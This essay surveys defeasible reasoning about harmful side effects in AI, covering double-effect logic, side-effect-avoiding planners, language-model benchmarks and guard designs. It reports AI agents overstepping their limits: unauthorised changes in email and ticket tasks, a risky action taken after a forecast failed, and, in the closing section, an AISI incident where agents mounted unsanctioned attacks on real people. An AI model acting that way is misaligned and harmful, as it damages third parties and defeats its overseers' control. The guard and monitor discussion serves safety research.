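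Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their program on two well-known problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves two. If the program deletes the third person from the first problem, the trolley still changes track and the two people survive, so his death is a side effect. If it deletes him from the second, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. The program permits switching and rejects pushing. Each theory had about 40 formulas, and the longest simulation took 1.1 seconds.

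Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write the inference with the ordinary symbol `⊢`, but note that it is non-monotonic because it includes the event calculus, a language for events and their effects similar to the situation calculus. They use it with axioms about what events leave unchanged. The means test depends on non-monotonicity because it requires the good effect to follow from all the premises and its absence to follow from some of them. In a monotonic logic, the full set would then imply that the two people both survive and die, so with consistent premises, no effect that occurs could be a means to another. The test works because, in the program, the trolley keeps rolling by default when there is no information about an obstacle.

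The first and third conditions are defeasible for a different reason. They depend on a failure to prove something. If somebody adds an axiom that forbids the action, the program no longer permits it, and this would be true even if the underlying logic were monotonic. But the program also clears an agent of bad intentions if it has no information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that the test can't verify a system whose intentions are hidden. They imagine two self-driving cars, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each car must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog, but only the car that doesn't like killing dogs passes the test. Pollock's worry about endless checks applies here too.

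The defeasibility comes from the program's default assumption that facts persist and from its use of negation as failure. The harm rule in the examples is strict, since anyone the trolley hits dies.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the means test becomes less intuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same object. In medicine they nearly always do. The bad effect "the patient has hepatitis C" mentions the patient, so the program would delete every premise about him, including those that explain why he will breathe better. It would probably classify the infection as a means to better breathing and forbid the transplant, although the virus does nothing to improve his breathing. A better test would delete only the premises about the infection.

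Read literally, the utility formula also leaves out the deaths that an action prevents. It adds up the fluents that an action starts and subtracts those that it ends. Nobody on the track is dead yet, so switching the trolley doesn't end anyone's death, and the formula counts the death that switching causes but not the two that it prevents. The simulations covered each problem with and without the action, so the published verdicts presumably came from comparing the two outcomes.

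The 2017 test cannot handle uncertainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities and applies them to Hal, the diabetic who has lost his insulin. In this version, Hal's next delivery arrives in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5, and waiting has −8.4.

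Kolker and colleagues' agent considers more than expected utility. It imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether another action would have avoided a moral violation and was, beforehand, less likely to lead to one. If so, the outcome counts against the action, and the agent chooses the action least likely to end in such an outcome. Suppose the only rule is not to cause Carla's death. Taking the insulin has a 25% chance of breaking it and waiting has none, so the outcomes in which she dies count against taking it. The agent can apply several moral theories at once, and the people responsible for the system can rank them. The method includes the likelihoods that ProCLAIM lacked, but somebody still has to judge severity. Kolker and colleagues warn that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

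### Reasons as defaults

In his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty treats a reason for doing something as a default rule. His theories consist of facts, defaults that connect facts with the actions they favour, and a priority ordering. When a fact triggers a default, the default supports its action unless a stronger triggered default conflicts with it. Horty thus adds priorities to Reiter's defaults and uses actions as their conclusions.

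In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) build Horty's theory into a system that controls another AI agent. GRACE's moral module works out which types of action are permissible. The agent then chooses an action, and a guard blocks it if it fits none of those types. A moral advisor, who could be a person or a committee, can criticise what the system did and give a reason.

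Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two defaults, the second of which has priority:

```
private(X)  →  protect(X)
wish(X)     →  follow(X)
```

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so the only triggered default tells the assistant to protect his location. It can't send help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds a third default, with priority over the first:

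```
foreseeable_harm(X)  →  report(X)
```

If the same message arrives again, the assistant has to report it. The privacy default stays in the theory and still protects other patients, but here the stronger default defeats it.

The patient then sends the message with a request not to intervene, which triggers all three defaults. Reporting still defeats privacy, but reporting and the patient's wish are not ranked against each other. GRACE therefore lets the underlying agent choose between reporting and respecting the wish, whereas without the request the agent had to report. If the agent decides to call for help, the guard checks the call and may block it if the number isn't an emergency number.

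The formal rules can also fail to protect the patient's privacy. The reporting default removes "protect the location" from the permissible types even if the agent decides not to report, and the guard accepts any action that fits one permissible type. The guard would therefore let an assistant that follows the patient's wish give his location to an advertiser. To prevent this, the theory would have to restore the privacy default whenever the agent doesn't act on the default that defeated it.

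In this example, GRACE's moral module extracts "harm is foreseeable" from the message and treats it as a fact. ProCLAIM infers a side effect, whereas GRACE here starts with the harm given and uses its defaults only to determine how to respond.

Jahn and colleagues report no evaluation, but they cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral module reduces performance, how reliably the system follows its norms, and whether it can learn from real human advisors.

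### Goals that leave out the harm

The therapy assistant first failed because nobody had written a rule about self-harm. In automated planning, a similar problem arises when the goal leaves something out, because a planner searches for actions that achieve its goal regardless of their other effects.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, made avoiding side effects a standard problem in AI safety. Its example is a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. An objective that covers only one aspect of a complicated environment implicitly gives the rest no weight.

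Current AI agents still have the problem. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents given full instructions with agents given incomplete or ambiguous ones. When the gap was in the constraints, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73 points. Someone who checked only task completion would miss the drop in compliance.

An agent may also observe a side effect without knowing that it is bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall but has no reason to avoid making another. In ProCLAIM's terms, the robot has derived `S` but not `g`.

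The simplest remedy is to penalise every difference from the initial state. Amodei and colleagues called this a "very naive approach", because the agent would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Later measures for reinforcement learning are more selective. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), relative reachability penalises the agent for losing the ability to reach desirable states, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The paper extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the penalty's strength while the agent runs, which gives guarantees about how often violations occur.

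### Planning around other agents' goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, brought the problem to classical planning. There, each action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false, and everything else persists. They define three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a change that the goal did not ask for.
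- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of achieving a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

A robot that finishes a job still holding the household's only screwdriver has caused a fluent side effect. It has also caused a goal side effect for anyone who needs the screwdriver and can't get it back.

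To compare plans, one lists the goals other agents might have and gives each a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it makes unachievable, so lower is better. If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent will want each goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to prevent that agent from achieving its goal.

Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. To minimise changes, the planner first achieves its goal and then applies a bookkeeping action to each fluent outside the goal. This action has cost 0 if the fluent has its original value and cost 1 if it doesn't. The lowest-cost plan therefore has the fewest fluent side effects.

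Keeping other agents' goals achievable takes more work. After achieving its own goal, the planner saves a copy of the state. It then acts as each of the other agents in turn, trying to achieve that agent's goal and returning to the saved state before the next attempt. Whenever it gives up on a goal, it incurs a penalty equal to that goal's weight. In an optimal solution, the first agent's actions leave the others able to achieve as much as possible.

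This inference is defeasible in a limited way. The planner assumes that any fact missing from the initial state is false and that nobody acts except as the plan describes, so adding a fact or an action can remove a predicted side effect. But each action's list of effects is strict, as in Reiter's successor state axioms.

In their main example, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three cells, which is a complementary action, and with the right route and cleaning it blocks only one goal. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, though not by the path it had planned. The planner derived the harm from oil's effect on movement, so nobody had to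 write a rule that oil is harmful.

Klassen and colleagues tested their methods on this example and on versions of three standard planning problems. Adding up the results for the ten distinct problems gives these totals:

| What the planner minimised | Unrequested changes | Goals blocked, of 27 | Particular plans blocked, of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its usual cost | 77 | 6 | 40 |
| Changes | 50 | 4 | 33 |
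| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | not reported |
| Blocked plans | not reported | not reported | 11 |

Minimising changes was a poor way to protect other agents. In the wildlife example, it reduced changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In one floor-tile problem, it reduced changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of problems. The problems also involved few goals, and in six of the ten, neither the ordinary plan nor the plan with the fewest changes blocked any.

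The methods are also slow. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while preserving goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting preparation. Tripling the number of objects in one problem by adding irrelevant duplicates raised preparation time from about 1 second to about 50.

The method accounts only for what each agent can do immediately after the plan, not for what happens if several agents act at once or pursue one goal after another. It also protects only the listed goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt the environment more to preserve those goals, and so block others.

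Their change-minimising method does not count the robot's own actions, so it would accept a thousand extra steps to avoid one change. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, instead minimise a weighted sum of action costs and changes. In their example, a truck at depot C has to take one package from C to A and another from B to C. Two plans have the same length, but one leaves the truck at A and the other returns it to C. The first changes six facts and the second four, since moving an object makes one statement about its location false and another true. The planner therefore selects the plan that returns the truck, although the goal does not require it. Pozanco and colleagues report that existing planners can solve the combined problem on several benchmarks.

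They also give a simpler method that penalizes changes as they happen, which can overcount. In a small example where three facts differ at the end, it counts five changes, partly because it includes a fact that one action removes and the next restores. For side effects, penalizing a temporary change may be correct. A painful procedure harms a patient even if the pain has gone by the time it ends, and comparing only the first and last states would miss this harm.

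### Planning with typical effects

All these planners assume that an action always has its listed effects. The work by Haldimann and colleagues on light switches relaxes this assumption, because its rules describe only what an action typically does. It also suggests a way to judge whole plans by adding up the ranks of the outcomes at each step.

An agent could then look for what Haldimann and colleagues call a safe plan, in which unintended outcomes are highly atypical. If harm requires two surprises of rank 1, the harm has rank 2, so the plan is safer than one in which one such surprise is enough to cause harm. Haldimann and colleagues leave the search for safe plans to future work.

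A measure like this would understate the risk of long plans. Suppose a plan has a hundred steps, and a surprise of rank 1 at any of them causes harm. The most typical harmful sequence contains one surprise and has rank 1, the same as in a plan with a single dangerous step. The rank doesn't reflect how many small risks a plan contains, so an agent that relied on it could prefer a long plan to a much safer short one.

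The rules also have to cover what an action doesn't change. With only the three rules about the light and dirty hands, an agent that pushes the switch can't conclude that the fuse will stay intact, because no rule excludes a blown fuse. Haldimann and colleagues considered building a general preference for few changes into the inference, but rejected it because the rule writer would then have no control over what should stay the same. Instead, they let the rule writer add a frame rule, for example that pushing the switch typically doesn't change whether the button is dirty. More specific rules, such as the one about dirty hands, can override it. Under rational closure, the drowning problem affects frame rules too. A blown fuse cancels this one, though the version based on system W keeps it.

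This kind of minimal change is a presumption about what will happen, so an agent can presume that most things persist and still be indifferent to what it changes. Klassen and colleagues' planner instead uses a preference about what to do.

### Minimising change or deriving harm

Minimising change works best when nobody foresaw the harm. A robot that avoids unrequested changes will go round a vase even if no rule mentions vases. The policy is also sensible where people generally want to find things as they left them, as in a kitchen that roommates take turns using.

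Minimizing unrequested changes works badly when a good plan has to change a lot. Suppose the only goal is to give a patient a new lung, and the donor has hepatitis C. If the hospital gives no antivirals, the only unrequested change is that the patient has the virus. If it gives sofosbuvir and velpatasvir in time, the patient avoids infection but is now taking two new drugs. A planner that counts changes would therefore choose the plan that infects the patient. Klassen and colleagues point out that some fluents could have greater weight than others. But whoever sets the weights has to know which changes are bad, and the policy was attractive because it seemed not to require this.

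The policy also treats improvements as side effects, so if an operation cures a second condition that the goal didn't mention, the cure counts against the plan.

A defeasible theory handles these cases well because it can distinguish between changes on the basis of reasons. It yields an objection to the untreated infection, but not to the antivirals or the cure. It typically fails by producing no warning, as when the therapy assistant had no rule about self-harm. As with an unopposed proposal in ProCLAIM, the lack of a warning doesn't show that the action is safe.

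Several methods can fill such gaps, but each depends on a person or system noticing the harm first. GRACE's advisor supplied the missing default only after the assistant had failed. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a language model drafts ethical rules for a particular planning problem. A person then edits the rules and rates their importance from 1 to 5, and the system converts them into action costs for an ordinary planner. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the model succeeded in 82.2% of its attempts to write the rules as planning code, so a person still has to check the result.

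An agent can also learn from experience. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), a system first learns that a light precedes being hurt. While trying actions at random, it presses a button after the light and is not hurt. With more trials, its confidence that pressing the button prevents the hurt rises from 0.31 to 0.99. The system had to be hurt several times to learn this complementary action, so no hospital would accept this way of learning about infected organs.

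Even a penalty for harm rather than change can make an agent less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The researchers also tried automatic feedback on errors, including a version that identified the code that had broken another team's tests. Their results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to carry them out. This is a reason to derive specific harms where possible, since an agent told what went wrong can change its method and still help.

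Preserving other agents' goals lies between the two policies. The planner needs no rule about oil, but it needs a list of goals the animals might have and a model in which oil prevents them from achieving those goals. It would miss a harm, such as pain, that leaves every listed goal achievable.

None of these approaches detects a harm that the model has no fluent for, such as the vase breaking. People have usually written planning models by hand for one task, with few fluents irrelevant to it. Models learned from data may have larger vocabularies, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete goals may then become an important issue for planners too.

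With a richer model, an agent could use both policies. It would first list every change it predicts beyond its goal, then use its defeasible theory to classify some as harmful and others as harmless. It would presume that the remaining changes need checking until it found a reason to count them as harmless. For the transplant, it would accept the two drugs if its rules implied they were safe, warn about an untreated infection, and ask a doctor about any change that no rule covered.

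The agent could have too many questions to ask. Even the wildlife plan with the fewest changes had 13 that nobody had requested, many of them presumably patches of oil. The agent would have to ask about oil once and apply the answer to every cell as a general rule that later cases can defeat.

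## Language models and defeasible reasoning about harm, 2024 to 2026

Planners and rule systems often miss a harm because nobody wrote down the fact that would have revealed it. Large language models have less of this problem because their training text covers subjects such as allergies, drug interactions and broken vases. In the terms of the transplant case, this gives them a very large background theory, so they can often connect an action with a harm that no designer listed.

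A model also needs a good consequence relation, which withdraws the prediction of infection when someone adds that the patient already has the virus, but keeps it when someone adds that the patient is left-handed. A model can fail to withdraw a conclusion when someone adds a defeater, or withdraw one when someone adds an irrelevant fact. A test has to measure both errors, because a model that never changes its answer will never make the second error.

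### The first tests

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested seven models on generics, general statements such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions. When a model accepted a generic, they added one sentence and asked again. The sentence was an exception ("penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("owls fly") or something irrelevant. None of these is a reason to give up the generic, yet agreement fell significantly for every model in every condition. On abstract generics such as "birds have property P", agreement fell to 0% for four models after an exception and below 20% for five after an irrelevant sentence. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets of generics when the added sentence was irrelevant.

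This experiment measures wrongful withdrawal of a general rule rather than of a conclusion about one case. Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as consistent with human nonmonotonic reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, whereas a classical reasoner would reject the rule.

*Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) tested GPT-4o on eight small sets of rules about imaginary creatures called Arkons, each in four versions. GPT-4o got 25 of the 32 problems right. Six of the seven errors came from two rule sets with cascading conflicts, such as "X is typically an Arkon", "Y is typically an Arkon" and "if X is an Arkon, then typically Y is not". Nothing follows about Y unless one rule has priority. GPT-4o made no errors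 on a rule set that stated which rule wins each conflict. Each problem gave all its information at the start, so the test measures neither kind of withdrawal.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced the ones they tested.

### Keeping a conclusion that new evidence defeats

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) measures both errors. Its program generates conversations about made-up words, so that a model can't rely on remembered facts. Each conversation starts with some general rules and a hypothesis, then adds facts one at a time and asks after each whether the hypothesis follows. A separate procedure computes the right answer. Sadhu and colleagues ran nine models on the main test set, which has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

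To measure failure to withdraw a conclusion, Sadhu and colleagues examined the turns at which a model had just answered "yes". They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. On problems with default rules, GPT-5.1 answered 3.5% of the defeating turns correctly, 93.5 percentage points below its accuracy on the supporting turns. Nearly all the models showed such a gap, which the researchers call confirmation bias.

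Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias when it reasoned at length before answering. Its gap was 1 point, compared with 67 points in its ordinary mode. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but it had a gap of 67 points on the same problems and no gap on problems about classes inheriting properties.

Some models identified defeating facts correctly but didn't apply them. After each new fact about default rules, Sadhu and colleagues asked about the hypothesis and then asked whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis on only 20.3% of those turns. Part of this apparent recognition seems to come from having just answered the question about the hypothesis. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions, recognition fell sharply for most of the models they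 retested, in one case from 97% to 26%.

How much ignoring a defeater matters depends on what the model concluded first. If it concluded that a plan was safe, ignoring a defeater such as the patient's penicillin allergy means missing a harm, whereas if it predicted a harm, ignoring a defeater means rejecting a safe option, such as a usable donor lung.

The results relevant to wrongful withdrawal concern classes arranged in a tree, where a fact about one branch should not affect another. When given such a fact, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer 36% of the time, and GPT-5.1 less than 1% of the time. Given the 3.5% figure, GPT-5.1's low rate may partly reflect a reluctance to change any answer rather than good judgement, although the two figures come from different kinds of problem.

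### Dropping a conclusion that still has support

Suppose two laboratories report that a donor has hepatitis C, and one retracts its report. A warning about the donor should stand, because the other report still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on cases like this, in which they removed a premise instead of adding a defeater. The model should drop its conclusion only if nothing else supports it.

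In the simplest task, the model chooses the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. The models averaged 100% accuracy before the withdrawal and 46.7% after it. When the withdrawal meant that another candidate should win, they averaged 93.1%.

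| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief written reasoning | Should change, with brief written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Tracking events in a story (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
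| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In some of the written reasoning, the model made the mistake of treating a candidate that had lost priority as if the user had withdrawn it, and compared only the other two. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on the task helped much more, but it improved performance on other tasks only modestly.

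These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhu and colleagues, whose models kept conclusions too long. Both sets of results would fit if the models respond more to how an update is worded than to what it does to the argument, as they may, since "withdraw" sounds like a request for a new answer. In DERELAB, when the hypothesis had already failed, Llama-3.1-70B labelled irrelevant but negative-sounding facts as weakening 83.9% of the time. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two sets of problems.

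### Working through a set of arguments

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on formal arguments of the kind Dung's framework evaluates. The benchmark has 1,440 problems across twelve tasks, and a program works out which claims stand. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved the most problems, with 82.4% at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came second with 62.9%. The comparison includes no Anthropic models and no proprietary OpenAI models.

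In the task closest to withdrawing a prediction of harm, the model receives a theory and an update and must list every claim whose status changes, with its new status. The model fails to withdraw a claim if it omits one that no longer holds, and it withdraws a claim wrongly if it lists one that still holds. Either error makes the answer wrong, so the overall score does not distinguish between them.

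Models often get most of a problem right but not all of it. Asked to work out which of several claims stand, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but solved only 35.8% of the problems completely. An agent that gets only one claim wrong when checking a plan could still miss a harmful side effect, such as an allergic reaction.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding answers that the program verified. Its success on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Success rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that require changing a theory, for instance to defeat an accepted claim or rescue a defeated one, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that mostly require working out what a theory supports. In a ProCLAIM deliberation, such a model would be better at producing objections and replies than at judging who had won. The training did not help on Belief-R,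 an existing test in ordinary language, where the model almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence required it, before or after training.

### Foreseeing what an action will do

None of these tests asks a model about its own actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which 11 models handled 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The researchers counted the changes that each agent made without permission:

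```
collateral damage = changes made \ changes authorised
```

This resembles the earlier definition of side effects as changes the agent does not intend, but it uses permission instead of intention. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject, and averaged 8.4% for other tasks. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket.

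These figures describe what the models did, not the damage that resulted. An authorised email may do more damage than an unauthorised comment, and the experiment does not establish whether the models predicted the effects of either.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested foresight more directly. They gave seven models recorded runs of an agent and asked whether the next action, or one several steps later, would break a safety rule. Several models found far fewer of the later violations, even where their overall accuracy did not fall much. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless, so a model can score well by rarely predicting a violation.

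They then gave forecasts to working agents. In one condition, an agent could ask for a forecast. In another, a guard checked eligible actions against a forecast and sent rejected ones back for revision. For digital office work, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

| Model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional | Safety, required | Completion, no forecast | Completion, optional | Completion, required |
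|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Requiring checks made all four agents safer at this work, but they processed about six times as much text. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

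The forecasts themselves may not have produced the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets very little done has few chances to do harm, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

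*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents imagine the results of their actions, much of the benefit comes from restating what they already know, which is a reason for modest expectations. This is roughly what one should expect, since inference draws out the consequences of premises without adding new premises. Imagining results can still help an agent that would otherwise overlook something. But an agent that trusts an optimistic forecast may act when the conditions for the action don't hold, causing a side effect it could have avoided by checking.

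### Giving the inference to a separate program

Language models contain a lot of knowledge but are unreliable at drawing and withdrawing conclusions, so a designer can have a model write the rules and a conventional program apply them. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a system. A user describes a fact or rule in plain English, and a language model translates it into a formal statement. Software checks the statement's form, and the user sees it in English and in formal notation before accepting it. An argumentation program then computes the grounded extension to determine what follows, without using the language model.

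The notation suits predictions of harm. Every defeasible rule has a name, and another rule can state an exception by denying that name. A version of the transplant case might read

```
infected_donor, transplant => infection  [r1]
early_antivirals => -r1                  [r2]
```

The program accepts `infection` when the donor's infection and the transplant are entered as facts. If the user adds early antivirals, `r2` undercuts the argument and the program labels `infection` as rejected. The rule `r1` stays in the program and can be used for the next patient. Users can also suspend an assumption and see which conclusions would change before they commit to it.

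As with ProCLAIM's test for relevant facts, rejecting a prediction of harm does not imply that the patient will stay healthy, so a hospital shouldn't take "rejected" as reassurance.

Bowers and colleagues report no user study and no accuracy figures for the model's translations. They require a language model to pass a set of test cases repeatedly before they offer it on their service. The user's confirmation is the main protection against a well-formed but false rule, and it works only if the user knows the subject. A missing rule is harder to catch because the user sees nothing on the screen to reject.

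*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that if the translation is unfaithful, a solver may make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct. Separating translation from reasoning at least lets a reviewer find out which one caused an error.

In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a model translates premises into first-order logic, and a solver tries to prove both a statement and its negation. If a proof lacks a link, the system proposes an extra premise, and a language model judges whether that premise is reasonable. The solver's logic is monotonic, so adding a fact can't make it withdraw a warning. The whole system might still withdraw one if the new fact led the language model to reject a linking premise it had accepted before, but then the language model would be doing the defeasible part of the reasoning.

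Deveci and colleagues mention other combinations that keep the defeasible reasoning outside the language model. LLM-ASPIC+ uses a language model to interpret a problem and a formal argumentation component to resolve conflicts. ARGUS represents a model's explanation of its own answer as a set of arguments. When new evidence requires a claim to be accepted or rejected, ARGUS computes the smallest repair to the explanation.

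### Reasoning together by dialogue

In ABDA-NL, the user mostly checks what the model has written. In 2017, Modgil proposed a more equal arrangement in which people and AI systems reason together by exchanging arguments. He drew on the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that people reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already believe, and that they reason better in discussion with others who want the right answer. The confirmation bias in DERELAB suggests that models could also benefit from an opponent, although that experiment did not test discussion.

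The proposal has a precise connection with defeasible consequence. Let D be a dialogue and B(D) the pooled premises, meaning everything the participants have asserted in it. Modgil defines what the dialogue supports as what follows from those premises:

```
D |~ α   iff   B(D) |~(a,s) α
```

The participants don't have to compute this directly. They can look at who is winning. A move that nobody has attacked is winning, and a move that somebody has attacked is winning only if every attacking reply is losing. Under certain conditions,

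```
some winning move in D claims α   iff   B(D) |~(a,s) α
```

The main condition is that the participants play "logically perfectly", meaning they put forward every argument that the pooled premises allow and the rules of the dialogue permit. Suppose a doctor mentions a patient's penicillin allergy while discussing something else, and a model later proposes penicillin. Both facts are in B(D), but if nobody combines them into an objection, the proposal is winning even though the pooled premises don't support it.

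Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, develop the idea for language models. They allow the pooled premises to be either what the participants say or everything they believe. The second option also requires the participants to be honest and volunteer what they know. If the doctor knows of the allergy but never mentions it, the participants may approve a dangerous plan even though they reason correctly from the stated premises. Withholding a premise under a monotonic relation can only prevent the participants from reaching a conclusion, but under a defeasible relation it can also lead them to accept one that their full knowledge would defeat.

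Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider honesty and thoroughness reasonable assumptions when everyone shares a goal. Thoroughness seems harder to satisfy because models often overlook the effect of a new fact, people tire, and the number of possible arguments can grow very quickly.

They therefore want dialogues for joint inquiry instead of persuasion. Participants should be able to attack their own arguments and to build an argument together, with one supplying, for example, a rule about a drug and the other a fact about the patient. The dialogue should also prompt people to fill in missing premises. If a user choosing a holiday says only "Dubai has unethical labour practices", the system should ask for evidence before letting the claim defeat a proposal. Experience with ProCLAIM also convinced them that general argument schemes are not enough and that ethical discussions need specialised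 ones.

By 2022, researchers had proved the correspondence for inquiry dialogues with incomplete arguments in ASPIC+, a standard system for structured argumentation. In 2024, proofs were still missing for dialogues in which participants also argue about preferences and values. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found in preliminary work that language models could classify arguments by scheme but confused similar schemes and had trouble identifying which critical question an argument answered.

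ABDA-NL explains each verdict as a game in which a proponent defends a claim and an opponent challenges it. The proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument belongs to the grounded extension, so the explanation matches the inference. AI agents can also read and edit a scenario, but the program examines the possible arguments itself. This removes the need for thorough participants only if someone has already entered the relevant premises.

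### From conclusion to action

A consequence relation determines what an agent should conclude about an action, but not whether the agent then refrains from it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that had access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

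In October, AISI published a follow-up. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* examines why the model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack. An agent could do this because it never concluded that the attack was harmful, or it could infer that the attack would lead to what ProCLAIM calls an undesirable goal and go ahead anyway. The second case looks like what happened in a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, where an agent in a simulated household task followed a forecast's suggestion, then took the risky action when that failed.

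If an agent considers the harm an action might do only when asked, routinely asking about it before each risky action could help. If the agent recognises the harm during the task and goes ahead anyway, better foresight alone would not change what it does. Something outside the model would have to be able to stop the action, as the guard in GRACE can.

Such a guard still has to recognise the harm. A second copy of the same model could check the proposed action without seeing the task, and the guard could block any action that the copy flags as harmful. Because the copy has no task to complete, it might flag an attack that the original carries out. But both copies would probably miss the same harms, so this check would be least useful against side effects that the model can't predict even when asked.
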